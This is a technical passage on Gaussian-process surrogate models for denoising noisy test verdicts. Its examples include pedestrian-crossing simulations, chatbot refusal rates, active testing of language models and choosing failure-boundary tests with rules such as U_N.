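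A tester who applied a 95% rule using the wider variance could withhold labels forever, no matter how many runs they did. With σ = 0.20 metres, a new reading cannot have a 95% chance of landing in a category narrower than about 0.78 metres, even if the latent outcome is known exactly and lies in the middle of the category.

If the car really would behave this unpredictably on the road, the wider variance is correct, and the tester should report the predicted near-miss rate of 36%.

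It's easy to use the wrong variance. The algorithm in Rasmussen and Williams returns the variance of the latent outcome, so the user has to add σ² to predict a new run. *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators* (Binois, Fadikar and Stevens, 2024) gives a formula that already includes the noise variance, which the user has to subtract to get the latent variance.

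### Estimating the noise and the length scale

So far σ, ℓ and τ have been given. In practice the tester usually has to estimate them, and the label can depend on the estimates. The table shows the results at 1.2 metres per second when one setting changes and the three readings stay the same.

| Noise σ | Length scale ℓ | Weight on the run at 1.2 m/s | Estimated gap | Chance of a near miss | Likelihood relative to the first row |
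|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.41 | 1.09 m | 25% | 1 |
| 0.20 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.69 | 1.01 m | 48% | 0.94 |
| 0.20 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 | 1.12 m | 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.10 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.59 | 1.04 m | 32% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.80 | 0.98 m | 70% | 0.24 |

The model's estimate stays close to the low reading when the noise is small or the length scale is short, but comes to depend mostly on the neighbouring readings as either increases.

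The last column compares how well each pair of settings fits the readings. It uses the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over every curve the prior allows. For n runs, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ (y − μ)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ) − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is higher for settings that fit the data better. The second is lower for settings flexible enough to fit almost any data, because they spread their probability over many possible results. A computer searches for the settings with the highest total, a method called type II maximum likelihood. The lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) show an example in which a short length scale fits the data almost exactly but a longer one has a higher marginal likelihood.

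Three readings are far too few for this method. The likelihoods for length scales of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 are nearly the same, but the chance of a near miss ranges from 48% to 14% across them. The readings give somewhat more evidence against very small noise. A tester with so few runs has to get the length scale from elsewhere, such as earlier tests or knowledge of the system.

Noise and length scale are hard to estimate separately because either noise or a short length scale can explain the same scatter. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and fitted the other settings, the noise estimate dropped to 0.00005, because the model treated the scatter as real variation. When they fixed it at 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, because the model treated real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood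 was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

Williams points out in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data. A search for the model's settings may stop at a lower peak, so testers should run it from several starting points. *Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes for Translational Modelling of Clinical Outcomes* (2026) deals with this problem in a small data set by putting stronger priors on the settings, which keeps the search near plausible values.

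Even the best-fitting settings are only estimates, but the usual formulas treat them as known. The 25% chance of a near miss is right only if σ is 0.20 and ℓ is 0.3. A more cautious tester could average the category probabilities over several plausible settings. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2025), in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, similarly sample many possible noise levels when the noise varies with the input, because a single best estimate makes the model overconfident.

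### Why some inputs should be run more than once

Repeats at one input separate noise from real variation. If readings at 1.2 and 1.3 metres per second differ, either the latent gap or the noise may have changed. If two readings at 1.2 differ, the latent gap cancels out:

y₁ − y₂ = η₁ − η₂.

The difference has a variance of 2σ², whatever the length scale. If one input is tested *a* times, the usual estimate of σ² is the sum of the outcomes' squared deviations from their average, divided by *a* − 1.

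Estimates of σ from repeated runs are rough. For normal noise, the typical error is about 24% with ten repeats and 7% with 100. If σ is the same at every input, the tester can combine repeats from different inputs. Two runs at each of 20 inputs give an error of about 16% and cover 20 inputs instead of one.

Gramacy's chapter tests the whole procedure on a small example. The latent outcome was a sine wave with an amplitude of 5, and the data were two noisy readings at each of eight inputs. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave a noise standard deviation of 1.24, when the true value was 1. In the crossing example, the same relative error would give a noise standard deviation of 0.25 metres instead of 0.20, which matters most for outcomes close to a boundary.

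Repeats also save computing time. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes the fit take about eight times as long. If an input has several runs, the model can use the average of their outcomes and replace σ² with σ²/a on the diagonal, where a is the number of runs at that input. This gives the same estimates from a smaller matrix. *Heteroskedasticity*, another chapter of Gramacy's textbook, fits data from 100 inputs with up to 50 repeats each. The fit took 163 seconds with every run entered separately and 0.03 seconds with the repeats combined.

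Noise often varies from input to input. When a robot pushes an object, one push may give nearly the same result every time, while another gives a wide range of results. The term σ²I then becomes a diagonal matrix with a separate noise variance for each run. If the tester assumes constant noise anyway, both the estimates and their uncertainties can be wrong. Gramacy shows this with acceleration measurements from motorcycle accidents, which are steady before the impact and noisy afterwards. A model with constant noise produced spurious wiggles in the steady part.

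Stochastic kriging estimates the noise separately at each input from repeated runs, and its inventors recommend at least ten repeats at every input. Binois and colleagues ran an epidemic simulator 100 times at each of 25 inputs and found that the separate variance estimates were still imprecise. They also describe models that fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance. These models need fewer repeats or none, because the second process estimates the noise at each input partly from neighbouring inputs. In the epidemic example, a model with constant noise was good enough to estimate the mean outcome, but not to describe how the noise changed between inputs.

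### Outcomes with several numbers

A tester may want to describe a drive by its hardest braking as well as its smallest gap. The simplest approach, which Tang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, is to fit a separate Gaussian process to each number, with its own noise and length scales. If a behaviour category is a rectangular cell, its probability is the product of the probabilities for each number:

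P(cell) = ∏ⱼ [Φ((uⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ) − Φ((aⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ)].

Here aⱼ and uⱼ are the cell's edges for outcome number j, and mⱼ and sⱼ are the estimate and its standard deviation.

Suppose that at 1.2 metres per second the estimated hardest braking is 5.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and anything above 6 counts as hard braking. The chance of hard braking is then 16%. Combined with the 25% chance of a near miss, this gives:

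| | Ordinary braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe gap | 63% | 12% |
| Near miss | 21% | 4% |

"Safe gap" has a probability of 75% and "ordinary braking" has 84%, but the most probable cell, which combines them, has only 63%. A rule that requires a minimum probability to assign a label will therefore leave more tests undecided as the outcome gains dimensions.

The product, 4%, is correct only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. A close pass and hard braking may well be positively correlated, and then the chance of both is higher than 4%. Given only the separate figures of 25% and 16%, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 16%. A multi-output Gaussian process can model this correlation with a kernel that covers the covariance between different outcome numbers as well as between different inputs. Tang and colleagues use one when the outcome is a 196-pixel image.

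The product formula does not apply when outcomes are correlated or categories are irregular. The tester can instead draw several thousand latent outcomes from the posterior, apply φ to each and count how often each label appears. Fitting the model requires a numerical outcome, so a tester whose judge returns only "refused" or "complied" needs a different kind of surrogate.

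## Surrogates for tests that return only a category

When a judge returns only "refused" or "complied", the usual surrogate model gives each prompt a hidden score that can take any value, smooths the scores, and converts each one into a compliance rate between 0% and 100%. An ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the labels, with "refused" coded as 0 and "complied" as 1, could predict impossible rates such as −10% or 110%.

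### From a hidden score to a behaviour rate

Write h(x) for the hidden score of prompt x, and r(x) for its behaviour rate, here the probability that a run returns "complied". A link function connects the two. A common choice is the logistic function:

r(x) = L(h(x)), where L(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

A score of 0 means a rate of 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%. The majority label changes at 0, so the score's distance from 0 acts as the margin.

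The scores have a Gaussian process prior, as the latent gaps did at the crossing, so the model expects similar prompts to have similar scores. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, give the prediction for a new input x* in two steps:

p(h* | data) = ∫ p(h* | h) p(h | data) dh

r̂(x*) = ∫ L(h*) p(h* | data) dh*.

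Here h is the list of scores at the inputs already tested, and h* is the score at the new input, x*. The first step finds which scores are plausible at x*, and the second averages the rate over them. Averaging pulls uncertain estimates towards 50%. For example, a score known to be exactly −2 gives a rate of 12%, but an estimated score of −2 with a standard deviation of 1.3 gives about 18%.

In regression, the prior and the noise are both normal, so the posterior is normal and has an exact formula. With categories, each "complied" label multiplies the prior by L(h) and each "refused" label multiplies it by 1 − L(h). These factors are S-shaped curves, so the posterior is not normal and the integrals have no exact solution. Batsch and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of scores and centres a normal distribution there, with the same curvature as the posterior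 at that point.

Repeated runs enter as counts. If a prompt complies in k of n runs, it contributes

L(h)^k · (1 − L(h))^(n−k).

The model therefore needs only one score per prompt, however often the tester runs it. At the peak of the posterior, the scores satisfy

h = μ + K(k − n·r),

where k − n·r lists, for each prompt, the observed number of "complied" labels minus the number the model expects. Each score is thus the prior mean plus a weighted sum of surprises at that prompt and at similar ones. Because r depends on h, a computer has to solve the equation by repeated adjustment.

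The model has no separate noise term because r(x) already describes how the label varies between runs, including variation from the chatbot and from the judge's mistakes. If human checks show how often the judge errs in each direction, the tester can use the earlier formula for judge errors to replace r(x) in the count formula with the rate that such a judge would report. The model then estimates how often the chatbot actually complies.

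### One odd result among similar prompts

Suppose a tester rewords a harmful request in five ways and runs each version once. The first four replies are labelled "refused" and the fifth "complied". Before the test, each version's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, which allows compliance rates from about 2% to 98%. Any two scores have a correlation of 0.8.

| Runs so far | Estimated rate for the fifth prompt | Chance that its majority label is "complied" |
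|---|---|---|
| Fifth prompt alone, one run: complied | 68% | 76% |
| All five prompts once: only the fifth complied | 40% | 33% |
| Four more runs of the fifth, all refused | 21% | 5% |
| Four more runs of the fifth, all complied | 69% | 88% |

These figures come from the Laplace approximation and may be off by a few percentage points.

The four refusals lower the estimate for the fifth prompt from 68% to 40%, so its denoised label becomes "refused". The fifth prompt's "complied" also raises the estimated rate for the other prompts to 28%, compared with 18% if all five had refused. The fifth prompt's label is still very uncertain, so a tester who requires 95% certainty would withhold it and run the prompt again. The last two rows show that four more runs can move the estimate far in either direction.

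For a harmful request, the tester should report the 40% rate as well as the label.

### Checking predictions against actual verdicts

The best test of a denoised label would be to compare both it and the single-run label with a reference label based on many repeated runs. Two studies of simulated systems come fairly close, but neither makes this comparison.

In an early case from vehicle testing, Batsch and colleagues simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam in a left-hand bend and recorded only whether it hit the last vehicle. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the width of the car's radar beam. They then used a Gaussian process classifier to map the boundary between collisions and safe stops.

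With 90 runs for fitting and ten for testing, the classifier made no errors on one data set and one error on another. The error was at a point right on the estimated boundary. Ten test points are very few, since a model that is wrong 20% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in nine. The map itself became more stable with more data. The largest distance between the boundaries from two differently sampled data sets fell from 4.5 to 1.25 when the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000. (The distance combines km/h and degrees, so it is useful only for comparison.)

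Batsch and colleagues left out sensor noise and treated the simulator's labels as correct. Their classifier therefore had to predict labels for cases between the simulated ones, but it did not have to correct wrong labels.

In the University of Ottawa thesis *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Jodat (2026) worked with noisy verdicts from systems including a network router, an aircraft autopilot and two self-driving programs. Between 0% and 79% of tests changed verdict within ten runs, depending on the system and the requirement.

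Jodat's surrogate is a set of readable rules instead of a smooth curve. One rule might predict a pass if the car drives slowly with no other vehicles nearby, and another might predict a failure if it drives fast at night in dense traffic. The program learns the rules from past runs and assigns a confidence to each. If a new test matches a rule with high enough confidence, the tester accepts the predicted verdict. Otherwise, the tester runs the test in the simulator.

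Rules with a confidence above 90% were right 89% of the time on average, and they wrongly labelled as passes fewer than 3% of the tests that should have failed. They gave verdicts for 30% of the tests for collisions with other vehicles in a simulated town, and for 80% of the lane-keeping tests on a simple road. Jodat also learned the rules again from ten different executions of the same tests. With the best method, accuracy varied by only about 4 percentage points on average, although many individual verdicts had changed. This supports the idea behind pooling, which is that a few wrong verdicts have little effect on a rule learned from many tests.

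The results do not show that the rules are more accurate than a single run. For systems where fewer than half the tests were flaky, Jodat checked the rules only on tests that gave the same verdict in all ten runs. A single run of such a test would almost always be right, so the rules probably did worse. For the flakier systems, the check included tests in which at least eight of ten runs agreed. Both choices leave out the tests that most need a denoised label, those whose verdicts split almost evenly. The rules do clearly save simulator time.

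### Using predicted failure rates to find failures

Other researchers use a surrogate's predicted failure probability to decide what to test next. They then count the failures or measure how well the surrogate ranks risky cases, so their results do not show whether the surrogate corrects wrong labels.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IRTest, which uses a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. The network estimates the probability of failure from a description of the starting situation. IRTest first trains the network on existing test results from a different agent. It then tests the target agent, mostly in situations where the network predicts failure, and retrains the network every 5,000 tests.

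Yang and colleagues tried this on two games for cooperating agents and on a simulated two-legged walker. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks failing cases above passing ones.

| Task | Average precision before testing the target agent | After 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents chase a fourth | 0.081 | 0.156 |
| Three agents move to landmarks without colliding | 0.119 | 0.592 |
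| Two-legged walker | 0.182 | 0.267 |

When fewer tests can be run, IRTest combines several existing networks and mainly adjusts how much weight each one gets. After 10,000 tests, this gave an average precision of 0.541 on the landmark task, compared with 0.213 for retraining a single network. However, one of the combined networks had already learned from the target agent, and a tester of a new system might not have such a network.

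The network's output is useful for ranking situations, but it is not a behaviour rate. In the chase game, only 5.8% of the situations that the network initially rated above 50% led to failure, and after 150,000 tests the figure was still only 25%. Treating every output above 50% as a predicted failure would therefore give mostly false alarms. One reason the outputs are too high is that Yang and colleagues train the network on equal numbers of failures and successes, so that it gets enough examples of the rare failures. Even a perfectly trained network would then return 50% for a situation with an average failure rate.

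Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, also use a network's predicted failure probability, but add a reward for scenarios unlike those already chosen. They found up to 83% more distinct failures than an earlier method when testing a simulated self-driving car, and up to 40% more when testing a parking agent.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to denoising through its definition of failure. The tests return a numerical safety measure, and a scenario counts as a failure only if the mean of that measure over possible runs crosses a threshold, so one unlucky run is not enough. The method combines a surrogate with runs of a cheaper system, such as a simulator, and finds up to twice as many failures as other methods. The paper does not report how many scenarios a single run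 would have mislabelled.

### Choosing tests or filling in results

Sometimes the tester needs only an average score, and the main expense is getting people to supply the right answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a surrogate can reduce this work.

In the first, the surrogate only chooses which questions people should answer. It favours questions on which it expects the tested model to do badly, since these affect the average most. Choosing hard questions more often would make the model look worse than it is, so a weight corrects for it. With N questions in the pool, a budget of M and a probability q of picking the question chosen at step m, the weight is

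v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If every remaining question is equally likely to be selected, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A question that is more likely to be selected gets less weight. The average of the weighted losses is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate can make the average less precise.

In the second approach, the surrogate also predicts the right answer to every question in the pool, and the tester averages the tested model's expected loss against those predictions. Any systematic mistake by the surrogate therefore directly affects the score.

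Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The surrogate was a language model with a few solved examples in its prompt. When it only chose the questions, the error in the estimated average loss was typically 32% lower than with random selection. Using the surrogate to fill in results worked well in one case but was otherwise clearly worse. The comparison put filling in results at a disadvantage, because the surrogate needed little compute and never learned from the new answers.

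Choosing which examples to test failed in one case because the reference labels were wrong. On the film reviews, the larger surrogate favoured examples where the tested model's answer strongly contradicted the data set's label. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 most extreme examples and found that 75% had the wrong reference label. The problem disappeared when they removed examples with very high losses. An unbiased sampling method reproduces the average of the labels it is given, including the wrong ones.

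A denoised label is itself a filled-in result, so the guarantee for the first approach does not cover it.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for testing generative models, gets much better results from filling in. It codes a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, then fits an ordinary Gaussian process to these numbers. Using no link function keeps the formulas exact. The model may occasionally predict a rate below 0 or above 1 for a single question, but this matters little when the goal is an average. The paper also tests a Gaussian process classifier with the Laplace approximation. With 1% of the questions, the classifier's error was 16.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.2 on another, compared with 6.2 and 6.5 for random sampling.

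Huang and colleagues compared sample sizes on four benchmarks and found that other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to get within one percentage point of the full score. This result is for the average score, which can be right even if many individual labels are wrong.

One variant rounds each estimate to 0 or 1 before averaging, turning it into a label. With the best version of the model, rounding raised the error on a law benchmark from 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points, though it reduced the error on some other benchmarks. Rounding discards small risks. If each of 100 questions has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, ten wrong answers are expected, but the rounded labels add up to zero.

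### Which prompts behave alike

In a driving test, a speed of 50 km/h is closer to 51 than to 70. Prompts have no such scale, so a common substitute is an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But similar meanings do not guarantee similar behaviour. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to open a lock, then help when the user adds that it is their own front door. It might also refuse two requests that have almost nothing in common except that both are about crimes.

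This choice changes a label in the example with five rewordings. With the same runs, lowering the correlation between the scores from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the estimated rate for the fifth prompt from 40% to 59%, which changes its label from "refused" to "complied".

Huang and colleagues compared three ways to measure similarity, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks.

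| What the model used to compare questions | Benchmarks with a smaller error than random sampling |
|---|---|
| Standard text embeddings | 2 of 9 |
| Text embeddings adjusted using earlier test results | 4 of 9 |
| Other models' results on the same questions | 9 of 9 |

When other models tend to get two questions wrong together, the result on one evidently predicts the result on the other better than when the two questions have similar wording. Other models' results also provide a good first guess for each question, which probably explains part of the advantage.

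The result for standard embeddings is less certain than it looks in the table. In a variant with no earlier results for either the model or the benchmark, they did better than random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. Less information should not help, so luck or the choice of prior mean may have a large effect with so few questions.

Embeddings were more useful for finding failures. When the surrogate used them to pick questions from a fixed pool, Gemini failed on 48% of the chosen reasoning questions, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. A rough measure of similarity can be enough to guide a search towards difficult questions, even if it is too crude to determine each question's label. Predicting which prompts will get unstable labels is also hard, and Larsen had only modest success.

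Other models' results are available only if someone has already run those models on the same prompts, so they can't be used for newly written prompts. The models also need to fail in similar ways. Huang and colleagues found that earlier results from a poorly matched model could make the error up to 100 times larger. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results and gives no estimate if the tested model's group contains fewer than three models.

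## Filtering noise while choosing the next test

A surrogate can help the tester choose the next run as well as relabel finished ones. The tester fits the surrogate to a few starting runs and uses it to score every candidate input by how useful a run there would be. Statisticians call the scoring formula an acquisition function. The tester runs the input with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and scores the candidates again, continuing until the budget runs out.

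In this loop, one bad reading can distort many later choices. At the crossing, the raw label at a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second was "near miss", but the denoised label was "safe". If a tester collecting different behaviours trusted the raw label, they would count "near miss" as found and stop looking for one. If a tester looking for the boundary between safe runs and near misses trusted it, they would see two boundaries, one on each side of 1.2, and might use the remaining tests on them even if neither exists.

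### Searching for new behaviours

Tang and colleagues designed the BEACON method for this goal. It usually starts with 20 random runs and fits a separate Gaussian process to each number in the outcome.

BEACON then draws one function, g, at random from the posterior. Each draw is a guess at the latent outcome for every input. Draws lie close to the posterior mean where there are plenty of data but vary widely where there are few, so an untested input will sometimes appear to have an outcome unlike any seen so far. This technique, called Thompson sampling, directs some runs to poorly known inputs without a separate setting for how much to explore.

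Each candidate input x then gets a novelty score:

α(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(g(x), m(xᵢ)).

The score is the average distance from the guessed outcome g(x) to the k closest posterior means m(xᵢ) of earlier inputs, where "dist" is any measure of distance between outcomes that the tester chooses. BEACON runs the input with the highest score, adds the observation to the data and refits the model. Tang and colleagues use k = 10. When they tried values from 1 to 20 on three functions with 12 inputs, the results were similar, except that k = 1 did worse on one function.

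The posterior means in this formula filter out the noise. Take k = 1 at the crossing, and suppose a draw predicts a gap of 0.90 metres at 1.8 metres per second. The nearest raw reading is 0.92 metres, so a score based on raw readings would be only 0.02, and the search would probably go elsewhere. The nearest posterior mean is 1.07 metres, which gives a score of 0.17 and shows a hole in the catalogue that the noisy reading would have hidden.

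To test this part of the method separately, Tang and colleagues replaced the posterior means in the score with the raw observations and left everything else unchanged. They compared the two versions on the Ackley function with four inputs, a formula with many small bumps that researchers often use to test search methods. They treated the function's value as the outcome, divided the range of values into 50 bins and started each search with 50 runs. At all four noise levels, the version with posterior means reached more bins, and its lead grew as the noise increased.

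This is direct evidence that filtering noise improves the choice of tests, but it is narrow. The Ackley function is a mathematical formula, and the added noise was the kind a Gaussian process assumes. The experiment also changed only how tests were chosen. Reachability counts the latent outcomes, so the result does not show how many raw labels were wrong or how many of them the surrogate would have corrected. However, the version with raw observations still used a smoothing surrogate for its random draws, so a search with no denoising might have done worse.

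The full version of BEACON covered more categories than the competing methods on various mathematical functions and on data about materials and molecules. On one function with two outputs, where most outcomes fell in the middle of the range and the rest in long tails, BEACON reached nearly 80% of the 100 cells, while the other methods stayed below about 40%. One competing method used the same surrogate but always ran the input whose outcome was most uncertain. This is a poor way to find new behaviours, because an uncertain input can easily have an ordinary outcome.

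An exact Gaussian process becomes slow after about a thousand runs, so larger campaigns need an approximation. Tang and colleagues used one that summarises the data with 100 representative points. They found that choosing the next test after 5,000 runs took less time with this approximation than it did after 1,000 runs with the exact model. On a function with 20 inputs, the approximate version found nearly three times as many behaviours as an evolutionary search.

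### A controller in a maze

The experiment closest to testing an AI system used a simulated ball in a maze. A simple controller with eight adjustable numbers steered the ball, which had 300 time steps to reach a goal from a fixed start. The eight numbers were the test input, and the outcome was the ball's final position.

Tang and colleagues chose a maze with a deceptive reward, which they defined as the share of the initial distance to the goal that the ball had covered by the end. A controller can earn a fairly high reward by driving the ball into a dead end near the goal, and small changes to that controller only lower the reward. A standard search for higher rewards often got stuck on such controllers. BEACON, which ignored the reward and searched for new final positions, was the only method that reached the goal in all 20 repetitions.

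The maze experiment shows that a search for new behaviours can find something that a search for high scores misses. This could be just as useful for finding failures. But we can learn little about noise from it, because it had no version with raw observations. Its controller also had only eight numbers, far fewer than the neural networks that steer cars and robots today.

### Aiming directly at the missing categories

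BEACON's score does not use the behaviour labels at all. A tester who already has a fixed list of labels could instead choose the input that is most likely to add a new one:

P(new category at x) = Σ P(f(x) lies in C | data), summed over the categories C not yet reached.

The surrogate already supplies these probabilities. If the tester at the crossing has established only the "safe" behaviour, the score is the chance of a near miss. That chance is 32% at 1.4 metres per second and 25% at the untested speed of 2.5, so the next run would be at 1.4.

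Tang and colleagues derive this rule but prefer the distance score for two reasons. Early in a project, testers may be able to judge how different two outcomes are before they know where to set the boundaries between behaviours. The number of categories can also become unmanageable, since ten intervals for each of six measurements make a million categories. In an example with one input and one outcome, the two scores ranked the inputs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings. The example does not show which rule finds more behaviours over a whole campaign.

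Neither objection matters much when the labels are "safe", "near miss" and "collision". The direct rule seems more natural for such a short, fixed list, but it depends heavily on a correct record of which categories the campaign has reached. If the tester counts the raw near miss at 1.2 metres per second, "near miss" drops out of the sum and every input's score falls to zero. A category should therefore count as reached only when the surrogate gives a high probability that at least one tested input belongs to it.

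UG-BEACON, a variant of BEACON for users with preferences, keeps the distance score but skips any input whose randomly drawn outcome falls in a region the user has excluded or already explored. In the search for images of handwritten digits, it found all ten digits faster than plain BEACON.

### Locating a failure boundary

A tester who wants a failure rate needs to know where passing turns into failing. Let c be the threshold between the two labels. If the tester reads the label from the surrogate's estimate m(x), the chance that the label is wrong is

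Φ(−|m(x) − c| / s(x)),

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the estimate. This misclassification probability has the same form as the error rate of a single run, with the surrogate's uncertainty in place of the noise.

Choosing the input with the highest misclassification probability as the next test works badly. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, point out that this probability is 50% everywhere on the estimated boundary, so the rule gives no way to choose between points there. The probability would be 50% even at a point the tester had already run a hundred times, if the estimate still lay exactly on the threshold.

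Engineers have developed many rules for choosing the next test when the simulator has no noise. These rules rely on the surrogate model's uncertainty dropping to zero at every input already tested, which pushes the search to new places. With noise, some uncertainty remains after a run. Pires and colleagues warn that these rules then tend to keep the search in one small area, so it can miss other regions where the system fails.

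They use a rule called U_N, which van den Eijnden and colleagues proposed in 2021. It picks the input where one more run should reduce the misclassification probability most:

U_N(x) = Φ(−|m(x) − c| / s(x)) − Φ(−|m(x) − c| / s₊(x)).

Here s₊(x) is the standard deviation after one more run at x, which the tester can calculate in advance. For the crossing, with σ at 0.20 metres, the rule gives:

| Walking speed | Chance of a wrong label now | Chance after one more run | Reduction, in percentage points |
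|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 11% | 6% | 5 |
| 1.2 m/s | 25% | 21% | 4 |
| 1.4 m/s | 32% | 27% | 4 |
| 2.5 m/s | 25% | 11% | 14 |

The label is least certain at 1.4 metres per second, but U_N selects 2.5 for the next test. The tester has never run the system near 2.5, so they would learn much more from one reading there than from a second reading at 1.4.

To avoid refitting the surrogate for every candidate, the formula assumes that a new run shrinks the uncertainty but leaves the estimate unchanged. Exactly on the estimated boundary, both terms are then 50% and the score is zero. A run there would still be useful, because the new reading would move the estimate to one side. If s equals σ, the run would lower the chance of a wrong label from 50% to 25% on average.

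Because of the shortcut, U_N selects inputs slightly to either side of the boundary. Lyu and colleagues, who use the same formula under another name, found that the selected inputs lay on both sides of a simple function's boundary and moved closer together as data accumulated.

Pires and colleagues estimate the failure rate by drawing a large sample of inputs in the proportions expected in use and counting how many the finished surrogate predicts will fail. The share of failures among the chosen runs would not give this rate, because the tester deliberately runs inputs near the boundary.

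### How many runs the rule needs

The resistance-and-demand example of Pires and colleagues needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 runs at the larger noise levels when all the inputs were fixed in advance. They then used U_N to choose the runs on two other test functions. The "four-branch" function has two inputs and four separate failure regions, so a search can easily find one and overlook the rest. Its true failure probability is 0.45%, and the estimate, starting from ten runs, settled near that value after about 200. The "hat" function has a failure probability of about 0.1% and is nearly flat around the boundary, so its labels are sensitive to noise. It also needed about 200 runs. Choosing three or ten inputs at a time worked as well as choosing one, which helps testers who can run several simulations in parallel.

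These numbers suggest a large saving, but they do not measure it, because the functions differed and so did the way the noise levels were set. Lyu and colleagues offer a fairer comparison from finance. The owner of a Bermudan option can cash it in on certain dates, and on each date there is a boundary between the prices at which to cash in and the prices at which to wait. Simulated price paths give only noisy information about where that boundary lies. For an option on two assets, they compared designs with 80 different inputs:

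| How the inputs were chosen | Runs per input | Average payoff of the resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 3 | 1.21 |
| In advance | 15 | 1.43 |
| Adaptively, with the same formula as U_N | 3 | 1.43 |

Adaptive choice gave the same payoff with a fifth of the runs. The saving was smaller for an option on three assets, where the best adaptive rule needed about half as many runs as a design fixed in advance.

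U_N did less well on a more realistic engineering problem. Pires and colleagues simulated a five-storey building frame with 21 uncertain properties, such as loads and stiffnesses. The frame failed if its top moved sideways by more than 50 millimetres, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The true failure probability was 0.51%, while counting failures in the noisy outputs gave 1.70%. After 150 starting runs and 1,000 more chosen with U_N, the typical estimate was 0.73%. The surrogate removed about four fifths of the bias, but the estimate was still more than 40% too high.

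Pires and colleagues could not establish why. Choosing several spread-out inputs at a time gave better estimates, so they suspect that the rule chose inputs too close to those already tested.

Their choice of variance may have contributed. For a given s, the U_N score is highest where the estimate lies

σ · √ln(1 + s²/σ²)

from the threshold. If s is the uncertainty about the latent outcome, it shrinks as data accumulate, and the chosen inputs close in on the boundary. But the variance formula that Pires and colleagues use is the one for a new observation, which includes σ² and so can never fall below it. They show that when s equals σ, the rule selects inputs whose estimates are 0.83σ from the threshold. In the building example, that is about 8 millimetres from the 50-millimetre limit. With the latent variance, the rule would not get stuck at that distance.

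U_N is also based only on the label at the input to be run next. A run at 1.3 metres per second would make the labels at 1.2 and 1.4 more certain too, but the score leaves out that benefit. Lyu and colleagues compared U_N with a rule that adds up the expected improvement over the whole range of inputs, and with two simpler rules that combine closeness to the boundary with uncertainty. They tested the rules on functions with one, two and six inputs, under four kinds of noise. With a standard Gaussian process and one or two inputs, each of the four rules came first at least once. With six inputs, the rule that adds up improvement over the whole range was best for three of the four kinds of noise. It takes much more computing time, so it makes most sense when a test has many inputs and each run is expensive.

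### Repeating an old test or trying a new one

When the surrogate points to a promising area, the tester can rerun an old input there or try a new one next to it. At the crossing, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.128 metres at 1.2 metres per second and 0.132 at 1.3, where there has been no run. One more run would change these figures as follows:

| Next run | Standard deviation at 1.2 m/s | Standard deviation at 1.3 m/s |
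|---|---|---|
| Repeat 1.2 m/s | 0.108 m | 0.117 m |
| Try 1.3 m/s | 0.113 m | 0.110 m |

When noise is the same everywhere, repeating an input exactly has little statistical advantage over testing a close neighbour, because the surrogate uses each reading to estimate results at nearby inputs too. In one experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the rules for choosing the next test could repeat inputs but typically chose at least 145 different ones in 150 runs. The few repeats were mostly at the corners of the input range, where there are fewer neighbours to learn from.

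Repeats become more valuable when some inputs are much noisier than others. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, work out exactly when a repeat is the better choice for a tester who wants accurate estimates over the whole range of inputs. A run at a new input x reduces the total variance, added up over the range, by

A(x) / (s²(x) + σ²(x)).

A(x) measures how much the latent outcome at x reveals about the outcomes everywhere else. It is the sum of the squared posterior covariances between x and all other inputs. The denominator is the variance of the new reading, so a noisy input is worth less. If B is the largest reduction available from repeating an old input, repeating is best when

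σ²(x) ≥ A(x)/B − s²(x) for every new input x.

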